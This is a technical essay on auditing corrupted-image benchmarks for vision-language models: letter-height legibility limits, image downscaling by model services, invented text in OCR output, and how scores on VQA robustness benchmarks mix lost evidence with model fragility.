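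Labels for hidden regions can also improve training. Brödermann and colleagues trained one model on first-stage labels and another on the final ones. The final labels raised mean IoU from 73.8 to 77.1 on MUSES and from 70.0 to 72.0 on ACDC, but made almost no difference on Cityscapes, which has no bad weather. Both ACDC and MUSES test models on some hidden regions, so part of the improvement may come from better guesses about those regions.

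### What a synthetic benchmark can copy

Someone who makes a corrupted benchmark already has the result of the second stage, because the labels are inherited from the clean image. The clean image is a better reference than a clear photograph taken on another day because it shows the same pedestrians and cars in the same places. Its outlines also fit the corrupted image exactly, unless the corruption moves pixels.

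Only the first stage remains, in which annotators who have never seen the clean image label what they can identify with certainty in the corrupted one. If they leave a pixel blank or give it a different class from the inherited label, that pixel becomes a candidate for the invalid mask.

Some of these differences will be ordinary disagreement. When two people annotated the same Dark Zurich images, they chose different classes for 6.5 per cent of labelled pixels, even though both had the daytime photographs. As with boxes, relabelling some clean images would show how much disagreement to allow for. Recording blanks separately from changed classes would also help, since a blank is the clearer sign that the annotator could not see what was there.

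Doing this for every corrupted copy of the 500 Cityscapes validation images would take about 86,000 hours, at 2.3 hours (half the MUSES average) for each of the 37,500 copies. The rotation design mentioned for boxes, with one corrupted copy per photograph, would reduce this to about 1,150 hours. Annotators could save more time by painting over the areas they cannot identify, as in Dark Zurich, instead of labelling everything else, but this would record how certain they feel without testing whether they are right.

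For detection and counting, the mask should also mark validity separately for the class and for individual objects, as MUSES does. In the blurred street photograph, the mask could then mark the dark band in the rack as valid for the class "bicycle" but invalid for the outlines of the five bicycles.

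## Checking whether text can still be read

Text is often among the first details a corruption destroys, because a single thin stroke can distinguish one character from another. Adding a bar turns a c into an e, and closing the left side with two short curves turns a 3 into an 8. An e has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so it needs at least five rows of pixels to show the strokes separately. By the blur formula given earlier, these strokes keep a tenth of their contrast when the letter is about seven times as tall as σ, or 7 pixels tall at severity 1 and 44 at severity 5.

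A reader can infer a missing letter in a word from context, but not a missing digit in a number. "Ph_rmacy" can only be "pharmacy", whereas a bus numbered 1_8 could be on any of ten routes. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives the example of food packaging, where "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts". A reader could supply that word without making out any of its letters, but would have to see the number beside it. A label audit should therefore be stricter about numbers, names and codes than about ordinary words.

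### How tall the letters must be

Letter height in pixels is the best simple predictor of legibility. Resolution in dots per inch (dpi) is less useful because it ignores type size. According to iDigBio's *Resolution Requirements*, a guide to photographing specimen labels, 16-point type at 200 dpi gives better results than 8-point type at 300 dpi. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so the type sizes are 44 and 33 pixels. In *Optimal image resolution (dpi/ppi) for Tesseract 4.0.0 and eng.traineddata?*, Willus Dotkom (2018) tested Tesseract, a conventional text recogniser, on more than two million characters. Its error rate varied with the height of the capitals in pixels, regardless of dpi or point size.

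Conventional recognisers need fairly large letters. According to Tesseract's documentation, quoted in EasyRPA's *Evaluating and Enhancing Image Quality for OCR*, 10-point type at 300 dpi has an x-height (the height of a lower-case x) of about 20 pixels. Accuracy drops below that size. In *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025), errors rose steeply for two recognisers once lower-case letters were shorter than 6 or 7 pixels.

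Recent VLMs can read smaller print if it is sharp. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes on a plain background. The codes were drawn from 22 characters, excluding look-alikes such as O and 0, so a blind guess would be right about once in five million attempts. Tang and Shin tested more than 20 models on computer-generated eye charts and on phone videos of packaging, books and other household objects.

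In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) drew paragraphs with letters 6 pixels tall and then enlarged the same images. The table lists the results of each test.

| Test | Height measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract's documentation | Lower-case x | Accuracy drops below 20 pixels |
| *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision*, two recognisers | Lower-case letters | Errors rise steeply below 6 to 7 pixels |
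| Vohra and Xu, codes on a small image | Capitals | Every model reads half the codes at 6 pixels or less |
| Tang and Shin, clean eye charts | Letters | Most models read at least 90% of characters down to about 5 pixels |
| Tang and Shin, phone videos | Average text height | Accuracy starts to fall at about 20 pixels |
| Shi, enlarged paragraphs, one model | Letters | Model recognises 49% of answers at 9 pixels and 86% at 15 |

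The same models needed letters about four times as tall in the videos as on the eye charts, probably because the video frames also contained blur, glare and compression damage. The minimum readable letter height measured on clean print is therefore only a lower bound for corrupted images.

Shi's result is a reason not to use a model to decide what is legible. Enlarging an image adds no information, so the letters that the model missed at 9 pixels but recognised at 15 were already present in the smaller image. An audit that relied on this model at 9 pixels would have wrongly marked more than a third of the answers as lost.

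Limits for people are harder to state in pixels, because someone looking at a file can enlarge it. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* estimates that a person with normal sight can read 12-point type from up to 1.2 metres away, but this assumes that people need as many pixels per letter as the recognisers do. An e needs five rows of pixels, which suggests a limit of about 5 pixels for sharp print. Grey shading can reveal a little more, which may be how some models read half the codes at just over 4 pixels.

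*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested whether people could read the text in 300 images, each containing one text drawn in contours and another in shading. Ten participants typed what they could read, with no limit on time or viewing distance. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read 99.7 per cent of the contour texts and 96.3 per cent of the shaded ones. At 64 by 64, they read none of the contour texts but 98.7 per cent of the shaded ones. The experiment doesn't establish a minimum readable letter height, but it shows that shrinking an image can make one text unreadable while another stays readable, so each word needs its own legibility label.

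### The model may receive a smaller image

Many VLMs shrink an image before processing it, which acts as a second corruption. An auditor may therefore be able to read text in the full-size file that is illegible in the smaller version the model receives.

An A4 page scanned at 300 dpi measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. On such a page, 10-point type has an x-height of about 20 pixels and capitals about 29 pixels tall. The table shows the effect on this page of the limits that Vohra and Xu list for two commercial services, a reduction to 72 dpi, and a model that accepts only images of 448 by 448 pixels.

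| Version of the page | Height of page | x-height | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 3,508 pixels | 20 pixels | 29 pixels |
| Newer Claude models | About 2,300 | 13 | 19 |
| OpenAI, "high" setting | About 1,890 | 11 | 16 |
| Earlier Claude models | About 1,310 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Reduced to 72 dpi | 842 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Fixed input of 448 × 448 | 448 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

A lowercase e has three horizontal strokes separated by two gaps. At 72 dpi, each stroke or gap is slightly less than one pixel tall. At 448 pixels, all five fit in fewer than three rows of pixels, so the bar that distinguishes e from c usually merges with the strokes above and below it. Capitals are still nearly 4 pixels tall at that size, so a heading in larger type could remain readable.

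Vohra and Xu measured the effect by printing the same codes on larger and larger backgrounds. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 to read half the codes, the capitals had to be 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu also compared the two Claude limits. The newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if shrinking alone caused the loss, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older one. The measured ratios for the two Claude models were 1.73 and 1.78 on the largest image and about 1.55 on the next largest, so shrinking explains much of the loss but perhaps not all of it.

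OpenAI's default setting keeps the full image but rejects very large ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, the service rejected the images for 215 of them. The model scored 50.7 per cent overall and 79.0 per cent on the photographs that the service accepted. A benchmark that counts rejections as wrong answers could easily make a model's vision look worse than it is.

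Tiling avoids much of the shrinking by cutting an image into pieces and sending them with a small overview. Using up to nine tiles raised the Claude and Gemini models' accuracy on these photographs by 11 to 15 percentage points. Tiling also raised the two Claude models' accuracy by 5 and 12 points on photographs they had received at full size, which shows that they had failed to use some of the evidence already in the image.

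A model that adapts to the size of its input image is not necessarily more robust to blur. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, a model of this kind and a model with a fixed-resolution encoder each lost 3 points under a blur of σ = 2. The test used only 100 items and was not limited to reading, so it is weak evidence about text. Resizing can do more harm than blur. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that VLMs are highly sensitive to corruptions that resample the image.

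Benchmark makers should check whether people can read the text both at full size and at the size the model receives. Vohra and Xu could predict the number of tokens, the units services use to measure images, for every eye-exam image that the services accepted. Benchmark makers can therefore calculate the reduction in advance for services that publish their size limits. If people can read a word in the full-size corrupted file but not in the reduced copy, the service's resizing has made it unreadable. Someone choosing a product should count that as a failure, but someone comparing models' visual ability should send a crop instead.

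### Reading a word and using it

A model may answer a question about text incorrectly even when it can read the text. Shi asked Qwen3-VL-8B to transcribe images of text and then to answer questions about them. When the letters were 15 pixels high, the model's transcript contained the correct answer to 84 per cent of the questions. The model answered 66.4 per cent of those questions correctly from its transcript, but only 55.7 per cent from the image. Most of the wrong answers were other names or terms from the same text.

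Models that reason in words before answering had little or no such gap (none for Gemini 4, 3.6 points for GPT-6.1), apparently because they copy out the evidence as they reason. A benchmark that asks for a transcript as well as an answer can distinguish text the model misread from text it read correctly but misused. Neither result shows whether a person could read the image.

### Benchmarks that keep the original text

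TextVQA-C, introduced in 2025, applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs. Blur and snow harmed the models' reading most. The reference answers come from the clean photographs and do not indicate whether a person can still read the corrupted text, so the scores do not show whether blur and snow made the text illegible or the models failed to read text that was still legible.

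Tang and Shin's benchmark, BSTRB, uses real degradation but has the same problem with its labels. Participants filmed text close up and then walked backwards for about eight seconds. GPT-5 transcribed the sharp opening frame, and the transcript became the label for up to six frames of the video. Between the first and last of these frames, the median letter height fell from 28 to 10.9 pixels.

A human expert checked the labels for the test videos and changed about a fifth of them. This check established what the text said, but not whether it was still readable in the later frames. Tang and Shin acknowledge that a label may include text that a degraded frame no longer shows, which would reward guessing. They estimated the letter heights in later frames from the size of the filmed object.

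The scoring adds to this risk because an empty answer contains none of the words in the label and so scores zero, even if the text is unreadable. A model that fills in likely words can score higher. The instructions told each model to output nothing if no text was legible, and GPT-5 did so on 14.5 per cent of the frames with text no taller than 20 pixels. Tang and Shin's own model, Hawkeye, got 70 per cent of words right in the test videos, compared with 57 and 61 per cent for the two models it was built from. That gain may come partly from better reading and partly from better guessing, but the inherited labels cannot be used to separate the two.

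### KIE-HVQA, a benchmark with legibility labels

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a benchmark that does record which characters are still readable. KIE-HVQA has 400 test items on documents such as identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and each item asks for a piece of information from the document. There are three sources:

- 100 questions from OCRBench, an existing test of text recognition;
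- photographs from WildReceipt, a collection of receipts, with questions written by VLMs;
- 200 made-up identity cards and other documents, which GPT-4o generated and the researchers completed in Photoshop.

For the existing images, software first located the answer and put a box around each of its characters. A program then damaged some of the characters at random, with effects such as blurring and covering. Several VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, classified a crop of each damaged character as visible or not. He et al. call the resulting annotations pixel-level, although the procedure labels whole characters.

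In the benchmark, the correct response depends on how badly each letter is damaged. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters, an "e" that is partly covered but recognisable, and a "ti" that is completely hidden. The model should list the "e" as damaged but include it in the answer, and leave spaces for the hidden letters.

A model receives separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final answer. Each score is

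1 − edit distance / length of the longer text,

where the edit distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The overall score is the average of the three.

This formula takes little off the final answer's score for invented characters. A model that writes "Beautiful" when two of the nine characters are illegible gets those two wrong and scores 0.78, while a model that stops after "Beau" scores 0.44. With a nine-digit identity number, a model could invent two digits, produce somebody else's number and still score 0.78. The separate score for unclear characters can penalise such a guess, but a score that rejects any invented digit would better serve a user who needs the number.

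The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored low. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0 and GPT-4o 30.2. He et al. trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to follow the benchmark's rules, and it averaged 58.1. They attribute the gain to fewer invented characters, but part of it may come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1), which suggests that legibility was not the main difficulty. The results table gives identical figures for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

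The legibility labels also have a weakness, because they come from models rather than people. He et al. list manual verification as a stage of their work but describe only the checks done by models. Asking people to type the damaged characters would test the labels directly.

### Fluent text that is not on the page

Older recognisers usually fail in an obvious way. In ccoderun.ca's *Tesseract and Image Dimensions* (2022), Tesseract found no text in a 6-point sample and turned an 8-point passage from the Canadian Charter of Rights into strings such as "egnts and treedons". VLMs tend to produce correct spelling and grammar whether or not they have read the words, so their errors are harder to spot.

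*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 text-reading systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mostly typewritten, and the scans, made from microfilm, contain only black and white pixels. The comparison uses character error rate (CER), the edit distance divided by the length of the true text.

Vision-language models had the lowest median character error rates. The best, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median of 1.7 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for Tesseract. Qwen's mean was 11.2 per cent because its error rates were very high on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page or kept repeating the same words.

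Invented words are the most misleading errors, but they barely affect CER. On a page of 2,000 characters, an invented ten-letter surname adds only about half a percentage point. Gardella and colleagues show VLM output for film too damaged to contain any readable text. Most of the models wrote plausible words, even though the prompt told them to mark unreadable text as illegible and not to invent any. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests that the words came from the models' knowledge of language.

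Damage does not explain every error, since models also added names to clearly legible lists and replaced people and countries with others. The study gives examples of these errors but does not count them, so it cannot show how often they occur or how much more common they are in damaged areas. The examples do show that a corrupted benchmark needs clean copies for comparison. Without them, its makers might blame the corruption for names that the model would have invented anyway.

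The task also affects whether models guess. When Vohra and Xu's codes were far too small to read, all seven models almost always responded that the codes were unreadable. On multiple-choice questions about photographs, the Gemini models often gave a confident wrong answer when the detail was lost. Vohra and Xu think this is because the choices always include a plausible guess. A test that uses only random codes may therefore make models look less prone to guessing than they are on ordinary questions.

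### Marking words "do not care"

Scene-text datasets, which contain photographs of signs, labels and other text in everyday surroundings, have long excluded unreadable words from scoring. In ICDAR 2015, for example, annotators outlined these words and entered "###" instead of a transcript. The evaluator ignores these "do not care" regions, as detection benchmarks do with objects flagged as difficult.

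Ignoring illegible words works well for evaluating text detection, but it is too lenient for transcription, because a model can invent a word without penalty. A corrupted benchmark should instead mark the word "unreadable" and accept only a blank or a statement that the text is illegible. These marks need to be made again at each severity, as do the flags for boxes.

### Labelling words and linking them to questions

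Most text in an image doesn't affect the answer to any question, so an audit can focus on the words that do.

1. On the clean image, box the words that each question needs and record their text and letter height. Include words that show where to look, such as "Total" on a receipt. If the same information appears twice, record that either copy is enough.
2. Corrupt the image and save two copies, one at full size and one at the size the model receives.
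3. Show each boxed word to people who have not seen the clean image. Let them enlarge it, and ask them to type what they see, with a mark for every character they cannot make out. Typing is a better test than asking whether the word is legible, because people may believe they can read a word and be wrong.
4. Show the word by itself to some people and in the whole picture to others. If only those who see the whole picture get it right, label it "inferred from context" instead of "read".
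5. Compare the typed text with the original, character by character for numbers and codes. Repeat the test on some clean words to find out how often people mistype legible text.
6. Keep a question only if people could read everything it needs.

Answering a question may require only part of a number, so links to individual characters are sometimes necessary. The table gives examples from a receipt with a total of 14.80 and from the blurred street photograph.

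| Question | Text it needs | Effect of losing one character |
|---|---|---|
| What was the total? | "Total" and every digit of 14.80 | Any lost digit makes the question unanswerable |
| Was the total more than 10? | "Total", the first two digits and the decimal point | The question survives the loss of the 8 or the 0 |
| What is the number of the bus? | Every digit on its front | Any lost digit makes the question unanswerable |
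| Is the shop a pharmacy? | The word "Pharmacy" or a green cross beside it | The question survives even if the whole word is lost |

Whether a word inferred from context counts as readable should depend on the task. For a question about the type of shop, "Ph_rmacy" is good evidence, since no other word fits. In a faithful transcript, the missing letter should stay marked as missing, because the sign may be misspelt. Numbers should count as readable only if people can identify each digit by sight.

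Benchmark makers who create their own documents can rule out lucky guesses by printing random text. *FocusVTC* (2026), a study of text stored as images, had a model transcribe passages of 60 nonsense strings in 15 fonts and eight sizes. It set the legibility limit at the smallest size with an average character error rate of 5 per cent or less. People could take the same test with corrupted text instead of smaller type, which would give a human limit by letter height for each corruption and severity.

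## Finding the questions that lose their answers

A blurred image can still contain the answer to one question but not to another, so an audit of visual question answering has to assess each pair of image and question. For example, suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows seven cups on a shelf and a jar whose label has letters 12 pixels tall, and it comes with three questions: "What room is this?", "How many cups are there?" and "What does the label say?"

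The cooker and the sink are hundreds of pixels wide, so the room stays recognisable at every severity of Gaussian blur. Letters must be about 7 pixels tall to stay readable at severity 1 and about 15 at severity 2. The label's letters fall between those heights, so it is readable only at severity 1. If the centres of the closest cups are 10 pixels apart, people can count the cups at severities 1 to 3. From severity 2 upwards, marking the whole image either "usable" or "unusable" would therefore be wrong for at least one question.

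The wording of a question also affects how much blur makes it unanswerable. "Are there more than three cups?" can still be answered under much stronger blur than "How many cups are there?", although both concern the same part of the image.

### Why counts are hard to audit

Suppose four of the seven cups stand in two tight pairs. Each cup is 8 pixels wide, the gap within a pair is 2 pixels, and all other gaps are at least 20 pixels. Blur fills the narrow gaps first. They keep about 68 per cent of their contrast at severity 1, 34 per cent at severity 2 and 10 per cent at severity 3. At severity 4 they disappear and each pair looks like one wide cup, so anyone counting the cups gets five instead of seven.

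Annotators can tell when a label is illegible, and will leave a blank if asked to type it. But they can miscount the cups on a blurred shelf without noticing. Three annotators might all confidently count five cups and be wrong, so neither their confidence nor their agreement shows that the gold answer is still valid. The benchmark maker has to compare their counts with the count from the clean image.

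Replacing the gold answer with "five" would be a mistake, because there are seven cups and an observant person may notice that two of the shapes are oddly wide. The image now supports only a weaker statement, such as "at least five". That is enough to answer "Are there more than three cups?" correctly, but the answer to "Are there more than six?" changes from yes to no.

A model's wrong count is poor evidence that the items have merged, because models also miscount sharp images. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave older VLMs clean pictures of one to four objects. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal features, to recover the count. For the five models that answered through a language decoder, probes on the image encoder's features were right 93 to 97 per cent of the time, while the text answers were right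 25 to 82 per cent of the time. The image features contained the count, but the models often failed to give it in their answers. An audit of counting questions therefore also needs each model's answers on the clean images.

### The main corrupted VQA benchmarks

In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) built an early large benchmark from VQAv2, a collection of open-ended questions about everyday photographs. Shot noise and zoom blur reduced accuracy most. Five of the six models lost 8 to 10 per cent of their score on clean images on average, and the sixth, PNP, lost 31 per cent.

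Lost evidence probably doesn't explain most of PNP's drop in score. PNP scored 64.8 per cent on clean images and between 41.8 and 46.0 under every corruption. Changing the brightness lowered its score by 19 points, almost as much as pixelation did, but lowered the other five models' scores by only 1 to 3 points. Without PNP, the average relative drop from changing the brightness would fall from about 6 per cent to 2.

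Ishmam and colleagues also combined five measures of error into a single robustness score. ViLT scored best, although it was less accurate than every other model except PNP. Two of the measures divide by the model's lowest error or its error on clean images, which penalises accurate models. For example, if a corruption removes the evidence for 5 per cent of the questions and both models get all of these wrong, error rises by 17 per cent of its clean value for ViLT and by 25 per cent for LLaVA-13B, the most accurate model.

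*VLM-RobustBench* covers more kinds of corruption, applying 49 types, most of them at three severities, to samples from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-style questions with ten options. The largest losses, 26 to 34 points on MMBench, came from the strongest "upsample" setting, which enlarges the image sixfold in each dimension. The description does not specify whether the enlarged image is then cropped to its original size, which would leave only a thirty-sixth of the scene. Without cropping, the image loses no detail, so the drop would be due to the models or to how they resize their input.

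Bench-C, from *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, draws its questions from six multiple-choice tests. The paper also discusses two other benchmarks from 2025. R-Bench covers real-world corruptions, and Qiu, Kan and colleagues presented the other at ICCV. The paper uses R-Bench's measure of relative robustness, which works like rPC but with accuracy as the score.

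*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) corrupts images and questions together, for example by blurring a photograph and misspelling a word in the question. Wan and Wang left out scene-text datasets and VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, because including them would have mixed the effect of a misspelt question with the difficulty of reading text in the image. The exclusion is sensible for their purpose, but it removes many of the questions that lose their answers soonest. TextVQA-C tests such questions but has no legibility labels.

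| Benchmark | Questions | Image corruptions | Models | Loss of accuracy | Check that answers survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and colleagues | 16,000 from VQAv2 | 14 types, 5 severities | 6 | 8 to 31% of the clean score, on average | None in the main text |
| Bench-C | 849 from six tests | 19 types, 5 severities | 13 | 4 to 11.5 points, on average | Tests of the selection only |
| *VLM-RobustBench* | 869 from MMBench, 532 from MMMU-Pro | 133 settings | 11 | Up to 34 points in the worst setting | None described |
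| Wan and Wang | 1,500 from GQA, OK-VQA and VQAv2 | 5 types, 4 strengths | 4 | 2.5 to 4.2 points with image and question both altered | Edited questions only |

Wan and Wang's software never edits numbers, negations or words for quantity and direction in the questions, and two annotators found that all 300 edited questions in a sample kept their meaning. Wan and Wang describe no similar check that the blurred, noisy and compressed images still contained the answers.

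Even so, their design offers indirect evidence. Qwen3-VL answered 658 of the 1,500 questions correctly on the clean input and in all 40 tests that altered only the image or only the question. For 26 per cent of those 658 questions, it failed at least one test that altered both, although these tests reused the corrupted images from the image-only tests. Because the model had answered correctly with each of those images, lost visual evidence probably does not explain the failures, unless those correct answers were guesses.

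Some operations in *VLM-RobustBench* change the correct answer to a question while leaving the relevant detail visible. Flipping the kitchen horizontally moves a kettle from the left of the sink to the right, and inverting the colours turns a white fridge black. The benchmark keeps the original gold answers, so a model that describes the altered image correctly is marked wrong on such questions. Accuracy on MMBench fell by 6.9 points under horizontal flips and 10.1 under colour inversion. *VLM-RobustBench* interprets these losses as a weakness of the models. Some of the loss must come from the models, but nobody can tell how much without correcting the answers.

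### What an average score hides

Average accuracy can fall by much less than the share of questions that have lost their evidence. Suppose a test has 400 questions with four options each, and a model answers them all correctly on clean images. A corruption then removes the evidence for 100 of them.

- The other 300 concern the scene or large objects, so the model still answers them correctly.
- The model can answer 40 of the 100 without the image, because the wording or general knowledge gives the answer away, as in "What colour is the ripe banana?"
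- It guesses the remaining 60 and gets about 15 right.

The model scores 355 out of 400, or 89 per cent. The corruption has removed the evidence for a quarter of the questions, but accuracy has fallen by only 11 points. On a test of only the 100 detailed questions, it would score 55 per cent.

Models can answer many real benchmark questions without seeing the image. When *VLM-RobustBench* removed the images, its nine main models still averaged about 41 per cent on MMBench, compared with 88 per cent on clean images. On MMMU-Pro they averaged 24 per cent without images and 36 per cent with them. Random guessing among ten options would score 10 per cent, so the text alone helped considerably.

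To allow for this, the study divides each loss by the number of points the model gains from having the image. The strongest "upsample" setting removed 66 per cent of that gain on MMBench. This percentage is more informative than the raw loss, but the divisor can be very small. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, or about 38 questions out of 532, so four changed answers would move its percentage by about 11 points.

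Benchmarks also understate damage when their questions need little detail. At its highest severity, the "downsample" corruption uses a scale of 0.15, which would shrink a picture 600 pixels wide to 90. This makes most labels unreadable, yet the four model families lost only 5 to 10 points on MMBench. The small loss reflects MMBench's questions more than the models' vision, because many of the questions evidently need only a rough view of the scene or none at all.

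Guessing also distorts relative robustness, because a model that scores near chance on clean images has little accuracy to lose. In the Bench-C results, Emu3-Chat looks more robust than Qwen2.5-VL because it kept 88 per cent of its clean accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL kept 83 per cent. But Emu3-Chat answered only 35 per cent of the clean questions correctly, and guessing alone would have given 25 per cent if the questions had four options. A later section explains how to correct scores for guessing.

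### Selecting the questions that models find unstable

If most questions are insensitive to corruption, it is natural to keep only the sensitive ones, as Bench-C does. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* describes a pool of 4,000 questions and three small VLMs that act as selectors. Each selector answers every question at all five severities of each corruption. For a question with K options, the variation in its answers is

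K / (K − 1) × (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each answer).

The variation is 0 if the selector gives the same answer all five times, as it does when it answers "kitchen" to "What room is this?" Now suppose the question is what the jar in the kitchen holds. The correct answer is coffee, and the other options are tea, sugar and salt. The selector reads the label at severity 1 and guesses after that, so its answers are coffee, tea, coffee, salt, tea. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the variation is 4/3 × (1 − 0.36), or 0.85.

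The label question scores 0.85 because four of its five images no longer contain the answer. It would get the same score if the label were readable and the selector varied in the same way. A high score can therefore indicate either a fragile model or a question that nobody could answer.

All three selectors varied on 1,750 of the 4,000 questions. From these, the researchers kept the 849 with an above-average total for variation and novelty, where novelty measures how much a question differs from those already chosen. This selection raised the share of questions about web pages, maps and charts and lowered the share about general impressions of a scene. Maps and charts contain small text and thin lines, which blur and compression remove early.

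To test whether the choice depended on one selector, the researchers repeated the selection without one of the three, which kept 641 to 690 of the 849 questions. The answers of the 13 tested models also varied strongly on the chosen set. These results show that the selection is not a quirk of a single small model, but not that the evidence survives in the image, because every model's answers will vary when a label has become unreadable.

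The 13 accuracy losses are consistent with widespread guessing. If every model guessed among four options on the same 26 per cent of corrupted questions and answered the rest as before, a model with a clean accuracy of a would lose 0.26 × (a − 0.25). For Qwen2.5-VL, which has a clean accuracy of 66.7 per cent, this predicts a loss of 10.8 points, and the actual loss was 11.5. The prediction is within 2.5 points of the actual loss for all 13 models.

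This means that differences in clean accuracy can account for much of the difference in losses, so ranking these models by points lost would mostly put the least accurate ones first. The 26 per cent may include questions that are still answerable but on which fragile models guessed.

Before selecting for unstable answers, benchmark makers can have people remove the image-question pairs that corruption has made unanswerable. Instability in the remaining answers does point to fragility. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that Bench-C does not estimate how often failures occur naturally, but without this check, the cause of the failures is also uncertain.

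### When mild corruption raises the score

Some studies have found that models answer more questions correctly when images are mildly corrupted. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* reports similar gains, although all 13 of its models lost accuracy on average, and cites earlier work that calls this effect the "visual quality paradox". If mild corruption can help a model, a benchmark maker might take a higher score as proof that the images still contain the details needed to answer the questions.

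The gains in *VLM-RobustBench* are too small to support that conclusion. On MMBench, slight noise and mild brightness changes raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or about 8 to 16 of the 7,821 answers from nine models. On MMMU-Pro, the average gains were below half a point. *VLM-RobustBench* suggests that the gains may be random variation.

Qwen3-VL-4B may only appear to be an exception. It scored higher than its clean result in 74 per cent of the corrupted settings on MMMU-Pro, but all these comparisons use the same clean run. In an average setting, corruption turned about 13 of its 532 answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the clean run happened to miss two or three borderline questions, most of the corrupted runs would look like improvements.

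Across all the corrupted images in Bench-C, 23 per cent of right answers became wrong and 10 per cent of wrong answers became right. Random guessing would produce much of the second figure. If corruption made models guess at random among four options on 31 per cent of the questions, 23 per cent of right answers would become wrong and about 8 per cent of wrong answers would become right. On a test where models already gave many wrong answers, these lucky guesses can outnumber the losses.

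Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how corruption affects the reliability of a model's confidence, using the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS). For each answer, they took the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right with 90 per cent confidence has a gap of 0.1. RAS is the amount by which corruption narrows this gap, with extra penalties in some cases, so a negative score means confidence has become less reliable.

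RAS also depends on whether the corrupted image still contains the evidence needed to answer. Suppose a model reads a clean label correctly with 90 per cent confidence, and corruption then makes the label illegible. If the model guesses with 30 per cent confidence, its gap is 0.7 when the guess is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, so its average RAS is −0.3. If it guesses with 90 per cent confidence, its average RAS is −0.6. The cautious model scores better, as it should, but its negative score still counts as damage even though it responded sensibly to an unreadable image.

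For questions that a model got wrong on the clean image, RAS tended to rise as corruption grew stronger. The researchers interpret this as instability rather than real correction. Losing evidence from the image would also raise RAS, because the gap narrows when a model goes from confidently wrong to unsure.

Mild corruption may still occasionally help, for instance by smoothing away a distracting pattern. A researcher could test this by counting how many wrong answers become right after the corruption, and how many do after a harmless alteration, such as saving the image again at very high quality. If the harmless alteration corrects as many answers, the corruption has not helped.

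A fall in accuracy at mild settings is sometimes easier to interpret. *VLM-RobustBench* found that glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels and smooths the result, lowered the Qwen models' accuracy on MMBench by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. If a model could answer a question from the more heavily blurred image, the milder one probably still contained the evidence. So at least some of the failures at low severity look like fragility in the models rather than lost evidence, provided that the higher settings only add smoothing.

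### Sorting questions by the detail they need

Benchmark makers can remove many invalid pairs before anyone looks at a corrupted image. They tag each question by the details it requires and then set a maximum severity for each tag.

1. Ask several models every question without its image, with the options in a different order each time. Put the questions that they keep answering correctly in a separate group, because these reveal little about vision.
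2. Tag the other questions using the clean image. A question can have several tags, since "How many red cups are there?" needs both count and colour.
3. Mark the part of the image that contains the evidence and measure the smallest feature that matters.
4. For each corruption, calculate the highest severity at which that feature survives. If a question has several tags, use the lowest limit.
5. Look for operations that change the answer, such as flips for questions about left and right. Correct the gold answer or leave out the pair.
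6. Have people check pairs close to the limit, because the calculations are only estimates.

| Tag | Example | What to measure | Corruptions that need care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | What room is this? | Size of the largest objects | Dense fog, very low contrast |
| Colour | What colour is the kettle? | Size of the coloured area | Greyscale, inversion, heavy JPEG compression |
| Position | Is the kettle left of the sink? | Distance between the objects | Flips, rotation |
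| Count | How many cups are there? | Smallest distance between neighbouring centres | Blur, pixelation |
| Text | What does the label say? | Height of the letters | Blur, downscaling, JPEG compression |

For Gaussian blur, the limits follow from the requirement that the detail keep a tenth of its contrast.

| Highest severity allowed | Blur width σ | Counts: smallest distance between centres | Text: smallest letter height |
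|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 2 | 2 pixels | 6 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 3 | 3 pixels | 9 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 4 | 4 pixels | 12 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 5 | 6 pixels | 18 pixels | 44 pixels |

Splitting each tag into size bands, as in the table, requires only one measurement per question and avoids most of the unnecessary exclusions that a single limit for all counting questions would cause. A single limit would be simpler, but it would have to suit the most crowded image, so it would exclude a photograph of three large bowls because another photograph shows seven small cups.

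As with flagged boxes, the clean score for comparison at each severity has to come from the questions that remain. Scoring each tag separately shows whether a model has trouble with counting, reading or colour.

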